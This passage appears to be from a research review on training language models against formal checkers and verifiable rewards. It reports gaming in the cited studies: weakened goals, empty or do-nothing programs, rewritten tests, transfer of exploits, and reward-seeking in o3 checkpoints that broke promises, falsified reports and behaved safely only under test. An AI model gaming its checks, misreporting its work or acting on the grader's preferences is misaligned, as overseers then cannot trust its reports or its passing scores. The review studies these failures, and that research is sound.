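| Assumptions hold, guarantees fail | 0 | 0.25 |
| Assumptions and guarantees both fail | 1 | 0 |

Standard synthesis counts a controller as a complete success even if it sabotages its surroundings and does nothing useful, whereas cooperative scoring ranks that outcome last. Bloem and colleagues reviewed the methods available at the time and found that each fell short on at least one of four goals: being correct, continuing to work when assumptions fail, continuing to try when success isn't certain, and cooperating with the surroundings.

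In one method, the controller loses if it breaks a guarantee before its surroundings break an assumption. This rules out a controller that never grants anything, but only because each grant is due at the next step. If the guarantee is that a grant comes eventually, there is no moment at which the controller has broken it, so the method no longer rules out a controller that never grants anything.

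Majumdar and colleagues instead require that the controller always leave its surroundings some way to meet the assumptions made about them. Their algorithm finds the intended strategy for the maze, in which the robots take turns, and its running time grows at the same rate as the usual algorithm's. They also prove that this requirement isn't a property of single runs, because it depends on what could still happen as well as on what did. A reward calculated from recorded runs therefore cannot test it, but a model checker can because it examines the whole controller. None of the training studies below uses such a requirement.

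### Driving plans ranked by a model checker

Yang and colleagues (see the first section) used NuSMV to check driving plans against 15 rules, then trained Llama 2 7B on about 3,000 pairs of plans with preferences based on the results. The share of rules that the model satisfied rose from 60% to above 90%, and the number of satisfied rules also rose on driving tasks outside the training set.

Some of this improvement made the plans safer. The original plan for a right turn checked for cars from the left, then for pedestrians, and then turned. NuSMV found that a car could arrive during the check for pedestrians. The plan written after training checked for both at the same time.

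The model could have raised its score by learning to always stop the car, which satisfies 12 of the 15 rules (80%), more than the untrained model's plans did on average. The other three rules require the car to move at some point after a green light, or at a stop sign when no cars are coming from either side. The trained model scored above 90%, so it cannot have learned only to stop, and the car does make its turns in the plans that the paper prints.

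These plans also show what the rules leave out. Before training, the model's plan for a left turn at a traffic light was to wait for the green arrow, wait for oncoming traffic to clear, and then turn. After training, its plan was to stop if the arrow isn't green and turn if it is. The new plan passes all 15 rules, while the old one failed one. No rule requires a check for oncoming cars when the arrow is green, so the model could drop this check without penalty, even though it would matter if an oncoming driver ran a red light.

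The rules also do not forbid turning left while a pedestrian is crossing. The only applicable rule requires the car to stop eventually if there is a pedestrian, so a car that stopped only after hitting the pedestrian would still satisfy it. This is a single example, and Yang and colleagues did not count how often training removed a precaution that the rules do not require.

The researchers also ran the controllers in Carla, a driving simulator. This was a useful test because the formal verification assumes that every action succeeds, which may not hold in a simulator. The simulator tests measured compliance with five of the 15 rules used in training, and compliance with each of the five rose. But a parked car satisfies all five, so without data on completed turns, journey times or collisions, we can't tell whether the controllers drove more safely or just drove less.

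### Robot programs that pass by doing nothing

A follow-up by Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, applied the idea to robot programs written by GPT-4o-mini. A model checker tested each program, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 100 programs that passed every rule. The probability that a program for a ground robot satisfied the rules rose to nearly 100%. Putting one worked example in the prompt, without training, had about the same effect. For other robots and rules, the probability rose by about 30% on average.

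All seven rules in the quantitative tests forbid actions under certain conditions. For example, the ground robot must not move after it sees a pedestrian, and the robot dog must not signal unless it has seen its target. A program that does nothing satisfies all seven. The method could therefore accept an empty program as a training example, and an increase in empty programs would look like an increase in safety.

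There is no sign that this happened. In demonstrations, real robots turned corners and fetched a backpack using verified programs. But the quantitative results cover only how often programs satisfied the rules, not how often they completed the task. The researchers used only rules of this kind partly because they could then prove that, under certain conditions, programs that are safe separately remain safe when run in sequence, but there is no similar theorem for completing the task.

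### Valid plans in familiar and unfamiliar domains

Much research on planning uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file defines the possible actions, and a problem file gives the starting situation and the goal. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* trained Qwen3-1.7B on 40,000 planning problems from ten domains, such as stacking blocks and moving cars by ferry. Some versions learned only by imitating a planner's solutions. Another imitated them for one pass through the data and was then rewarded based on results from VAL, a plan validator. The rewarded version wrote its plans in a compact format that was harder to learn by imitation.

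| Training | Valid plans in the ten trained domains | Valid plans in two new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, three epochs | 82.9% | 0% |
| Imitation in the compact format, three epochs | 72.2% | 0% |
| Imitation in the compact format, one epoch, then VAL rewards | 78.1% | 0% |

VAL's rewards worked well in the trained domains, given that only 51.9% of the model's plans were valid at the start of this stage. In the new domains, every version failed on all 500 problems.

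This is a failure to generalise rather than exploitation. In the new domains, the plans were mostly well formed and seldom included an impossible action, but they went in circles or wandered without reaching the goal. VAL's reward gave such plans +0.1, but this does not explain the failure, because the model trained only by imitation failed in the same way without ever receiving a reward from VAL. Exploitation would also have produced poor plans that passed at a high rate, and VAL rejected all of these.

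The reward scale did contain an incentive to write nonsense. As the first section explained, malformed output scored 0, while a well-formed plan with an unmet precondition scored −0.1. The difference looks negligible next to the +1 for a valid plan, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group. The researchers sampled three plans per problem. If two contain impossible actions and one is malformed, the standard formula gives the malformed plan an advantage of

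$$\frac{0-(-0.067)}{0.047}\approx 1.41$$

When the model finds no valid plan for a problem, a malformed plan can have the same advantage as a valid plan in a group with two malformed ones. Training would then encourage malformed output on those problems as strongly as it encourages success elsewhere. The model doesn't seem to have learned to write malformed plans, presumably because after an epoch of imitation training it rarely wrote any that the reward could reinforce.

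Results differed greatly between domains. On parking problems, the model trained with VAL's rewards produced 14% valid plans, compared with 62% after three epochs of imitation in the same format. The model with VAL's rewards may have had too little imitation training, since imitation in the ordinary format reached only 10% on these problems after its first epoch. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the reward did harm.

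The study reports only the share of plans that were valid, so its results don't show whether training on VAL's rewards made plans longer or more wasteful. A plan in which the ferry makes ten unnecessary crossings before delivering its cars counts the same as one that takes the shortest route.

### Models that write the planning problem themselves

In many systems, the language model translates a request into PDDL and an ordinary planner finds the plan. If the reward depends on whether the planner succeeds, the model can earn it by making the problem easier, much as the models that wrote Dafny specifications could leave out clauses. For instance, given a request to stack three blocks in order, the model could write a goal that includes only two of them.

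*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens by comparing each generated problem with a reference version of the task, as a withheld check. The results are averages over four domains.

| Method | Planner succeeded | Planner succeeded and the problem was faithful | Unfaithful share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted without training | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
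| Trained on the planner's success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Trained with the full method | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

The model trained only on whether the planner succeeded produced more problems the planner could solve than the prompted model did, but fewer of those matched the intended task. Unfaithful successes, in which the planner solved a problem that didn't match the task, made up 14.2% of the trained model's outputs and 7.7% of the prompted model's. The most common fault was a weakened goal, found in 38% of unfaithful successes. These results are the clearest sign of exploitation among the planning studies here. However, the prompted model saw worked examples and could consult the planner up to six times per problem, so its results don't show exactly what the trained model could do before training.

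In the full method, the model also learns to predict whether the planner will succeed and to repair failed problems using the planner's error messages. The reward for its first attempt includes a bonus based on its own prediction. Zhang and colleagues argue that sharing most parameters between these roles leaves fewer opportunities for exploits.

It is surprising that this works so well, because the model learns its predictions from the planner's verdicts, and the planner also succeeds on weakened problems. Even so, the predicted chance of success averaged 0.76 for faithful successes and 0.48 for unfaithful ones, perhaps because unfaithful problems resemble those that fail. In one domain, the method without the predictor solved none of the problems according to one of the paper's tables, but solved 13% of them faithfully according to another, so the size of the improvement needs confirmation.

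*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* includes a reference version of the task for every request in its benchmark, so researchers can measure whether the resulting plans match the reference as well as whether the planner finds any plan.

### Drone flights with an extra requirement

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-VLA*, give the best evidence on how adding formal requirements affects a robot's ordinary task. They first trained a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements to fly a drone through a simulated warehouse and visit certain regions in order. They then added STL requirements on the drone's position and separately measured whether the drone satisfied them and whether it completed the task.

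Their method has two stages. The model first imitates flights that satisfy a requirement. It then trains on pairs of flights with the same task and similar starting conditions, where one flight satisfies the requirement and the other violates it. The researchers compared this method with direct training on the robustness score. These are the results for requirements that appeared in training:

| Training on the requirement | Requirement satisfied | Task completed | Average robustness |
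|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 90.5% | −0.35 |
| Imitation only | 61.7% | 87.2% | 0.49 |
| Imitation plus robustness reward | 76.2% | 68.5% | 1.62 |
| Imitation plus doubled robustness reward | 78.8% | 45.0% | 2.33 |
| Imitation, then preference pairs (Logic-VLA) | 82.0% | 89.0% | 0.81 |

The three runs, trained by imitation alone or with an added robustness reward, used the same starting model and the same flights, so the weight on robustness very probably caused the fall in completed tasks. Doubling the weight raised satisfaction by only 2.6 percentage points and lowered task completion by 23.5 points. Average robustness rose considerably, so the model mostly widened its margin on requirements it already met.

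This fits the theory of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, because a robustness score can keep rising after the drone meets the requirement. Vacuous satisfaction is an unlikely explanation, because the requirements use "always", "eventually", "and" and "or", without conditional rules.

Logic-VLA avoided nearly all of this loss. Across three sets of requirements, two of which did not appear in training, it raised satisfaction by 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points and lowered task completion by 1.5 to 1.8 points. The 1.8-point drop was measured on 560 flights per model. If the flights are independent, its standard error is about 1.9 points, so the true effect in that set could be zero or a loss of several points.

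The pairing probably helps a great deal. Both flights in a pair attempt the same task, so preferring one puts little pressure on task completion. In terms of the covariance result, the pairing keeps the correlation between the rewarded and unrewarded properties small. The training objective also penalises the model if it gets worse at reproducing the satisfying flights. The researchers didn't test the pairing and the penalty separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

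The result applies to requirements that don't conflict with the task, which Wang and colleagues assume. They do not report collisions, smoothness of flight or energy use, none of which the requirements covered.

### What the studies measured besides the reward

The five training studies differ in whether their quantitative results include anything that the checker did not reward.

| Study | What the checker rewarded or selected for | What else the researchers measured |
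|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, driving plans | Number of driving rules satisfied | Nothing (the simulator tests used the same rules) |
| Yang and colleagues, robot programs | Passing every safety rule | Nothing (the tests on other robots used similar rules) |
| *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* | Mainly valid plans | Nothing (the tests in new domains also measured valid plans) |
| Zhang and colleagues | The planner's success | Faithfulness to the request |
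| Wang and colleagues | Satisfying the STL requirement | Completion of the ordinary task |

Three of the five studies measured only the properties they rewarded, so the lack of reported harm in them is weak evidence that none occurred. In the other two, training directly on the checker's output came with a worse result on the property the checker left out, and a more careful method avoided most or all of the damage. None of the three robot studies measured comfort, efficiency or hazards that its rules didn't cover.

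A benchmark by Torshizi and colleagues shows why it helps to count broken rules and completed tasks separately. Their own system uses STL while the robot is working, not as a training reward, so it offers no evidence about training. They also tested SmolVLA, a learned robot controller, on 49 combinations of a task and a constraint. It broke the constraint in 66% of cases and completed the task safely in 14%. In the remaining 20%, it apparently neither broke the constraint nor finished the task. A score based only on violations would have counted these cases as successes.

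Even this benchmark covers only constraints that someone wrote down. To find out whether training removes other precautions, researchers would have to add hazards that the rules do not mention. For example, they could run Yang and colleagues' two left-turn plans in Carla with an oncoming driver who ignores a red light.

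## Measurements of behaviour that no specification covered

Researchers have looked for changes in refusals, general ability, code quality and attention to the grader. Most measurements so far come from models rewarded for matching a known answer or passing unit tests. A few come from models rewarded by Lean or by static analysis, which examines code without running it. How well the results apply to formal checkers varies by property.

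### Refusal of harmful requests

Cho and colleagues tested their covariance theorem on six models trained with RLVR, all built from Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. For five, the training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, and for one, it rewarded code that passed tests. For comparison, the researchers tested two 32-billion-parameter models that other groups had fine-tuned to imitate worked mathematical reasoning.

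Each model received 1,418 prompts from five sets. The largest set, I-BeaverTails, has 1,000 prompts covering many kinds of harm. The others contain 178 requests for hate speech, 100 unsafe requests about physical safety, 100 harmful questions and 40 prompts on divisive topics such as immigration. Two language models graded the answers. One scored harmfulness from 0 to 4, and the other, the HarmBench classifier, labelled each answer harmful or not.

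On average, RLVR lowered the harmfulness score by 0.019 and the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points. Imitation raised the score by 0.83 and the share by 24.8 points. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR maintains safety while improving reasoning.

These averages combine models that moved in opposite directions. The table shows each model's share of harmful answers, which is the average of its HarmBench rates for the five sets, weighted by the number of prompts in each set.

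| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on mathematics (GRPO) | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics (GRPO) | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code (GRPO) | 14.5% | 15.2% |
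| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics (GRPO) | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average decrease comes entirely from the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to most of the prompts before this training. The rate of harmful answers rose in the other four models, most clearly in the 32B model, which was the safest at the start. Its rate on I-BeaverTails went from 9.9% to 15.7%, a difference of almost four standard errors if the two sets of answers are independent. The researchers' statistical test could not detect this because it checked only for an average rise across all the models.

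The two graders also give conflicting results for some models. The model trained on code gave slightly more harmful answers according to HarmBench, but its average harmfulness score from the other grader fell by 0.21. Both graders' results show an increase in harmfulness for the 32B model, whose average score rose by 0.19.

These experiments suggest that RLVR does less damage to refusals than imitation does, but they do not support the claim that it leaves refusals unchanged. In runs that started from the same 32B model, RLVR raised the share of harmful answers by 4 percentage points, while the two imitation runs raised it by 15 and 34. The runs used different training data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. Cho and colleagues themselves cite two works from 2025 as evidence that safety can erode under reinforcement learning, whether it is used alone or with imitation.

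The test prompts also had no system message or chat formatting, and each ended with an instruction to think step by step. A model trained to refuse in ordinary chats may refuse less often in this format, so the measured rates may not match those in normal use.

It is hard to predict how training on a formal checker's rewards would affect refusals. Lean proofs look less like conversation than worked solutions in English do, so training on them might change a model's conversational behaviour less. But in a long training run on Lean alone, with no KL penalty, nothing in the objective would preserve refusals either.

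### General ability of a Lean prover

The LongCat team compared *LongCat-Flash-Prover* with the company's earlier general reasoning model, LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, on eight tests that do not involve Lean.

| Test | Subject | Earlier model | Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-25 | Competition mathematics | 99.6 | 97.7 |
| HMMT-25 | Competition mathematics | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Competition mathematics | 78.6 | 77.3 |
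| AMO-Bench (English) | Competition mathematics | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| AMO-Bench (Chinese) | Competition mathematics | 56.8 | 57.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 80.5 | 79.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 82.8 | 81.8 |
| OJBench | Programming | 42.2 | 41.8 |

The prover scored lower on six tests and higher on two, averaging 0.9 points lower overall. The team concludes that training for formal reasoning weakens informal reasoning somewhat and calls the loss acceptable.

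The differences are small, and the team does not report margins of error. AIME-25 has 30 problems, and each score is an average over 16 attempts, so a drop of 1.9 points means about nine more wrong answers out of 480. The two gains are on AMO-Bench, the mathematics test on which both models scored lowest, so the prover did not get worse on every mathematics test.

"Loss" may also be the wrong word, because the prover never had the earlier model's scores. Its training began from an early-stage version of that model, before it became a finished reasoning model. The team then used the earlier model to write some training examples and mixed in general data on conversation, science, coding, tool use, knowledge and safety. The comparison is therefore between two long training processes that share a starting point and differ in more than Lean's reward.

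The result shows that a developer can build a strong Lean prover that remains about as good at general reasoning as a model trained for that purpose. Because the training included general data, the result does not show what Lean's reward would do without it. All eight tests measure reasoning, so they do not show whether the prover became worse at conversation or at refusing harmful requests, although the team included training data for both.

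### Security and maintainability of code

Much larger changes appear in code. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write Python programs under three rewards. The first was the share of unit tests the program passed. The second was 1 if a static analyser found no defects and 0 otherwise. The third combined the two.

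The analyser resembles a formal checker more closely than unit tests do, because it applies fixed rules to the whole program instead of trying a few inputs. For security, it traces whether text from a user can reach a sensitive operation without passing through a safety step. For maintainability, the researchers used MyPy, a type checker that reports missing type annotations and operations on the wrong type of data. Neither tool proves that a program is secure or maintainable. The security analyser relies partly on rules of thumb and tends to err towards reporting a problem.

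In one set of tasks, SafeSQL, the model writes programs that query a database. If a program pastes a user's text directly into the query, an attacker can type in their own commands (SQL injection). A secure program sends the text separately, so the database never treats it as a command.

The table gives results for the 7B model on SafeSQL, on a set covering 17 types of security weakness, and on a set of algorithm problems. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of programs that passed all the unit tests, and the second is the percentage in which the analyser found no defects.

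| Reward | Database queries | 17 security weaknesses | Algorithms (type checks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 64.7 / 88.2 | 29.9 / 39.0 | 59.0 / 15.8 |
| Unit tests only | 87.1 / 5.9 | 78.0 / 34.8 | 66.7 / 15.0 |
| Static analysis only | 63.5 / 100 | 34.1 / 83.5 | 56.5 / 94.4 |
| Both | 85.9 / 100 | 75.6 / 82.9 | 66.7 / 92.3 |

#### The effect of rewarding only unit tests

After training with unit tests as the only reward, almost none of the model's database programs were secure. The analyser found no injection risk in 75 of the 85 test programs before training, but in only 5 afterwards. The secure share also fell in the smaller models, from 54% to 5% at 0.5B and from 46% to 8% at 3B. The analyser was not part of this reward, so it served as a withheld check.

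Before training, 50 of the 7B model's 55 working database programs were secure (91%), compared with 25 of the 30 that failed (83%). If training had only made working programs more common, security would have improved slightly instead of collapsing. Training seems to have spread a general habit, probably pasting the user's text into the query. This matches the "training picks strategies" column of the constructed example. However, these counts cover only one program per task, so they mix differences between tasks with differences between programs for the same task.

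These measurements also show a limit of the forecasting method suggested in the theory section. Before training, that method compares how often a property appears in passing outputs with how often it appears in all outputs. For these database programs, it would have predicted a gain of about 3 points, but the actual change was a loss of 82 points.

Elsewhere the changes were smaller. On the set with 17 weaknesses, the share of secure programs fell by 4 percentage points at 7B, 5 at 3B and 22 at 0.5B. The share of 7B programs that both worked and were secure still rose from 11% to 29%, because many more of them worked. On the algorithm problems, the share that passed the type checks barely changed at 3B and 7B, but fell by 4 points at 0.5B. These models rarely wrote type annotations before training, so there were few to lose.

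#### The effect of rewarding only static analysis

In early experiments on a different dataset, Yao and colleagues rewarded only the absence of defects. The model learned to write empty code or nothing but comments, since an empty program has no defects.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on the quality of model-written code, concludes from cases like this that training on quality rewards alone leads to degenerate code. The later results of Yao and colleagues are less extreme. When the analyser provided the only reward, the 0.5B model's share of working algorithms fell from 20% to 4%, but the 7B model still solved about as many tasks as before in all three sets. Larger models can evidently satisfy the analyser and still solve the tasks, at least for the length of these runs.

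#### Rewarding both

The combined reward kept nearly all the gain in working programs and brought security to between 83% and 100% at 7B parameters. This is encouraging for cases where the missing property can be written as a rule. But the same analyser supplied part of the reward and graded the results, so the scores may include programs that pass its checks without being more secure.

Kadam tested this possibility on two Gemma 4 models. Reinforcement learning had rewarded the models for writing programs that passed tests and had few findings from static analysers. Kadam compared each model with its version without this training, sampling four programs from each and using the same ranking method to choose one of the four.

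| Measure | 31B model: untrained → trained | 26B model: untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability findings per 1,000 lines | 19.2 → 12.9 | 20.7 → 14.0 |
| Programs with a security finding | 35.6% → 27.7% | 38.3% → 28.9% |
| Working and secure on CWEval | 55.4% → 56.2% | 50.4% → 53.2% |
| Working and secure on BaxBench | 40.1% → 38.2% | 37.1% → 38.5% |

The first two rows come from analysers and show a clear fall in findings. The last two come from running the programs against tests and real exploits. Their differences are within the margin of error, about 8 points for CWEval and 4 for BaxBench, so a moderate improvement in security could have gone undetected.

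A formal proof that a program never passes unsafe input to the database would be better evidence than an analyser reporting no problems. But the proof would cover only that weakness, and whoever wrote the specification would have to think to include it.

In Kadam's tests of 13 current models, more capable models wrote more maintainable and secure code, but not more efficient code. These results do not suggest that code becomes worse in every unrewarded respect, but they are weak evidence about the effect of any one reward because developers train these models on many things besides unit tests. The strongest coding agents still wrote working but insecure code in about four in ten tasks on SusVibes, a benchmark based on real repositories.

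Side effects like those in the database programs could easily go unnoticed. Kadam found 124 studies that used training to improve code quality. Of these, 114 also measured whether the code worked, but only 15 measured any aspect of quality that the training did not target.

### Length and readability

Some drift in output length comes from the training algorithm, not the checker. The usual form of GRPO divides each token's contribution to the update by the output's length, so it penalises each token of a long wrong answer less. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.6, the penalty per token is 0.0006 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.0003 for one of 2,000. Kadam cites research which found that this "artificially increases response length", especially for incorrect outputs.

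The same bias would affect a model trained on Lean or Dafny. The LongCat team avoided it by dividing every output's contribution by the same constant, the maximum length allowed in training. The team also favoured short solutions with few calls to outside tools when it selected examples for the model to imitate. A change in the length of a prover's outputs may therefore reflect choices like these as well as the reward.

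Longer reasoning does not necessarily produce longer code. According to Kadam, nobody had directly measured the connection when the review appeared.

Kadam measured readability and other aspects of maintainability. On a five-point scale, two people rated code from the Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning 0.07 points higher than code from the untrained versions, with a margin of error of about 0.26. Ratings from two language-model judges were slightly higher for the trained 26B model and not clearly different for the 31B model. Training on tests and static analysis therefore had little effect on how readable people found the code. Because the reward included style rules, the result does not show what happens when a checker tests only correctness.

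Harmonic's engineers observed that their model kept writing informal comments in its formal proofs after they stopped requiring them. This is the nearest evidence on the readability of formal proofs, but it does not show whether a mathematician could follow them. Proof length is a poor substitute for a reader's judgement, because a very short Lean proof that relies on one powerful automatic command can be harder to understand than a long one.

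### Exploits learned on one task and used on another

A model that learns to exploit a flaw in one checker may start to look for flaws elsewhere. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied this with a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test for the answer, and it can edit both. It earns the reward if the test passes. The researchers evaluate the expression against the original puzzle as a withheld check.

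The flaw, like the one in the LongCat run, lets the model change the conditions under which the software judges its answer. In the LongCat run, the model could edit the text around the theorem.

With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to exploit the flaw. The other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers also tried fine-tuning models on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but about 1.2% of the 15,599 they kept were exploits.

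These few examples changed the result for some models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned the exploit from reinforcement learning alone, but with the examples it used the exploit on 96% of puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B almost never used it, even after the same preparation. Expert iteration with a formal checker carries the same risk, and DeepSeek's small prover may have learned its exploit that way.

The examples also influenced which exploit the models used. The fine-tuned 7B model nearly always rewrote the test, while a 3B model trained with reinforcement learning alone instead changed the target to a number it could reach.

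Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems with up to three visible tests and other hidden ones. They used another language model to look for solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer. They report that exploitation carried over to these problems and that reinforcement learning strengthened this effect.

Both settings involve Python programs and tests, so going from one to the other is a fairly short step. DeepSeek's exploit depended on a fault in older versions of Lean and would not work elsewhere. A general habit of looking for ways around a task could transfer from Lean to other work, but the puzzle experiments do not test that.

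*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports related results from four controlled environments, where models learned shortcuts such as overstating their confidence in their answers, changing a score they had access to, and behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test. In some cases the ordinary performance score stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove.

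Training on exploitation can also affect behaviour that has little to do with tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 research by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic among the evidence that training on overt exploitation makes models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. One proposed explanation is that the models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

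Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy. The training prompt tells the model that the exploit is acceptable, so the model can earn its reward without disobeying its instructions. Højmark and colleagues note that the method can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere. If the developers know about a flaw in a formal checker, fixing it is more direct.

### Sensitivity to the grader's preferences

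Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied reward-seeking, a tendency that can exist without any exploit. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model acts the same as one that follows the developers' intentions. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developers want.

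The method has three steps:

1. Language models write thousands of articles, memos and other documents about an imaginary world. In one version, the grader prefers one coding style (such as single quotation marks) and users prefer another (double quotation marks). In the other version, the preferences are swapped.
2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on each version. The documents describe only what the grader and users prefer, not how AI models behave.
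3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, with no mention of these preferences in the prompt, and the researchers count how often each copy uses each style.

Let $R_1$ be how often the first copy uses single quotation marks, and $R_2$ how often the second does. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

If the beliefs make no difference, Δ is zero. A positive Δ means the model follows the grader more than the users. The documents have to describe a conflict between what the grader rewards and what users want, because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing.

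The researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most comparisons. The main exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. This may be because the original model already favoured the grader.

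#### Growth during the training of o3

They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the opposing side was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When two of those three opposed each other instead of the grader, the gap changed much less. A general improvement in absorbing the documents should have widened all the gaps, so it is a poor explanation for the growth. However, the evidence for growth was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

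Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
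|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For the early checkpoint, Δ is about 0.7, so the odds of a broken promise roughly doubled when the model believed that the grader rewards finishing. For the late checkpoint, Δ is about 4.2, so the same belief multiplied the odds by almost 70. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

The late checkpoint broke the promise less often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it was not less honest in every case. Its beliefs about the grader's preferences had more influence on its behaviour, which makes its good behaviour depend on how it expects to be scored.

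Højmark and colleagues also tested models that others had trained to exploit graders. Usage of one coding style differed between copies with opposite beliefs by an average of 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to exploit graders. For Kimi K2.5, the difference rose from 2 points to 15. Training that rewards exploitation can therefore make a model more attentive to the grader in general, though the size of the effect varies widely.

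#### What the models' reasoning reveals

Models sometimes discuss the grader in their written reasoning. In a separate set of tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the early and late o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of cases but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have underestimated how often the models took such actions, and could easily have missed the growth during training, since the two checkpoints discussed the grader about equally often.

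Højmark and colleagues describe similar findings from Anthropic. Researchers there examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders became more common during training. Training can therefore also change how fully a model's reasoning reflects what it is doing, without affecting the pass rate.

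#### Specialised provers and general models

These results come from general models trained on many kinds of task, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of a formal checker. Even a perfect checker would not necessarily prevent reward-seeking, because a valid proof earns the same reward whether the model's goal is to prove the theorem or to get Lean to accept the proof. A better checker leaves fewer opportunities for exploitation, but it does not penalise a model for attending to the checker.

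The variety of tasks may matter more. *Physics of RL* examines how likely a model must be to reason about reward at the start of training for this reasoning to dominate by the end. In its toy model, sufficiently diverse training can make the reasoning dominant however rare it is at first. The threshold is roughly a straight line when the initial probability and the diversity of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

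The Beam rule for the growth of a behaviour gives a similar line. Suppose training covers N equally common types of task. On each type, the model uses a habit specific to that type with probability h, and on every type it reasons about reward with probability s. If both are equally successful, a single habit makes up h/N of all outputs and the general reasoning makes up s. The general reasoning then grows faster at first when

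$$N>\frac{h}{s}$$

With h at 10% and s at 0.1%, this requires more than 100 types of task. If s is ten times smaller, it requires ten times as many.

By this argument, a specialised prover that trains only on Lean is more likely to learn tricks that work in Lean than a general tendency to pursue whatever graders reward. The risk of learning that general tendency would be greater for a general model that trains on Lean proofs alongside coding, science questions and office work. Adding formal tasks to such a mixture would make the reward more accurate on those tasks, but it would also make the training more diverse.
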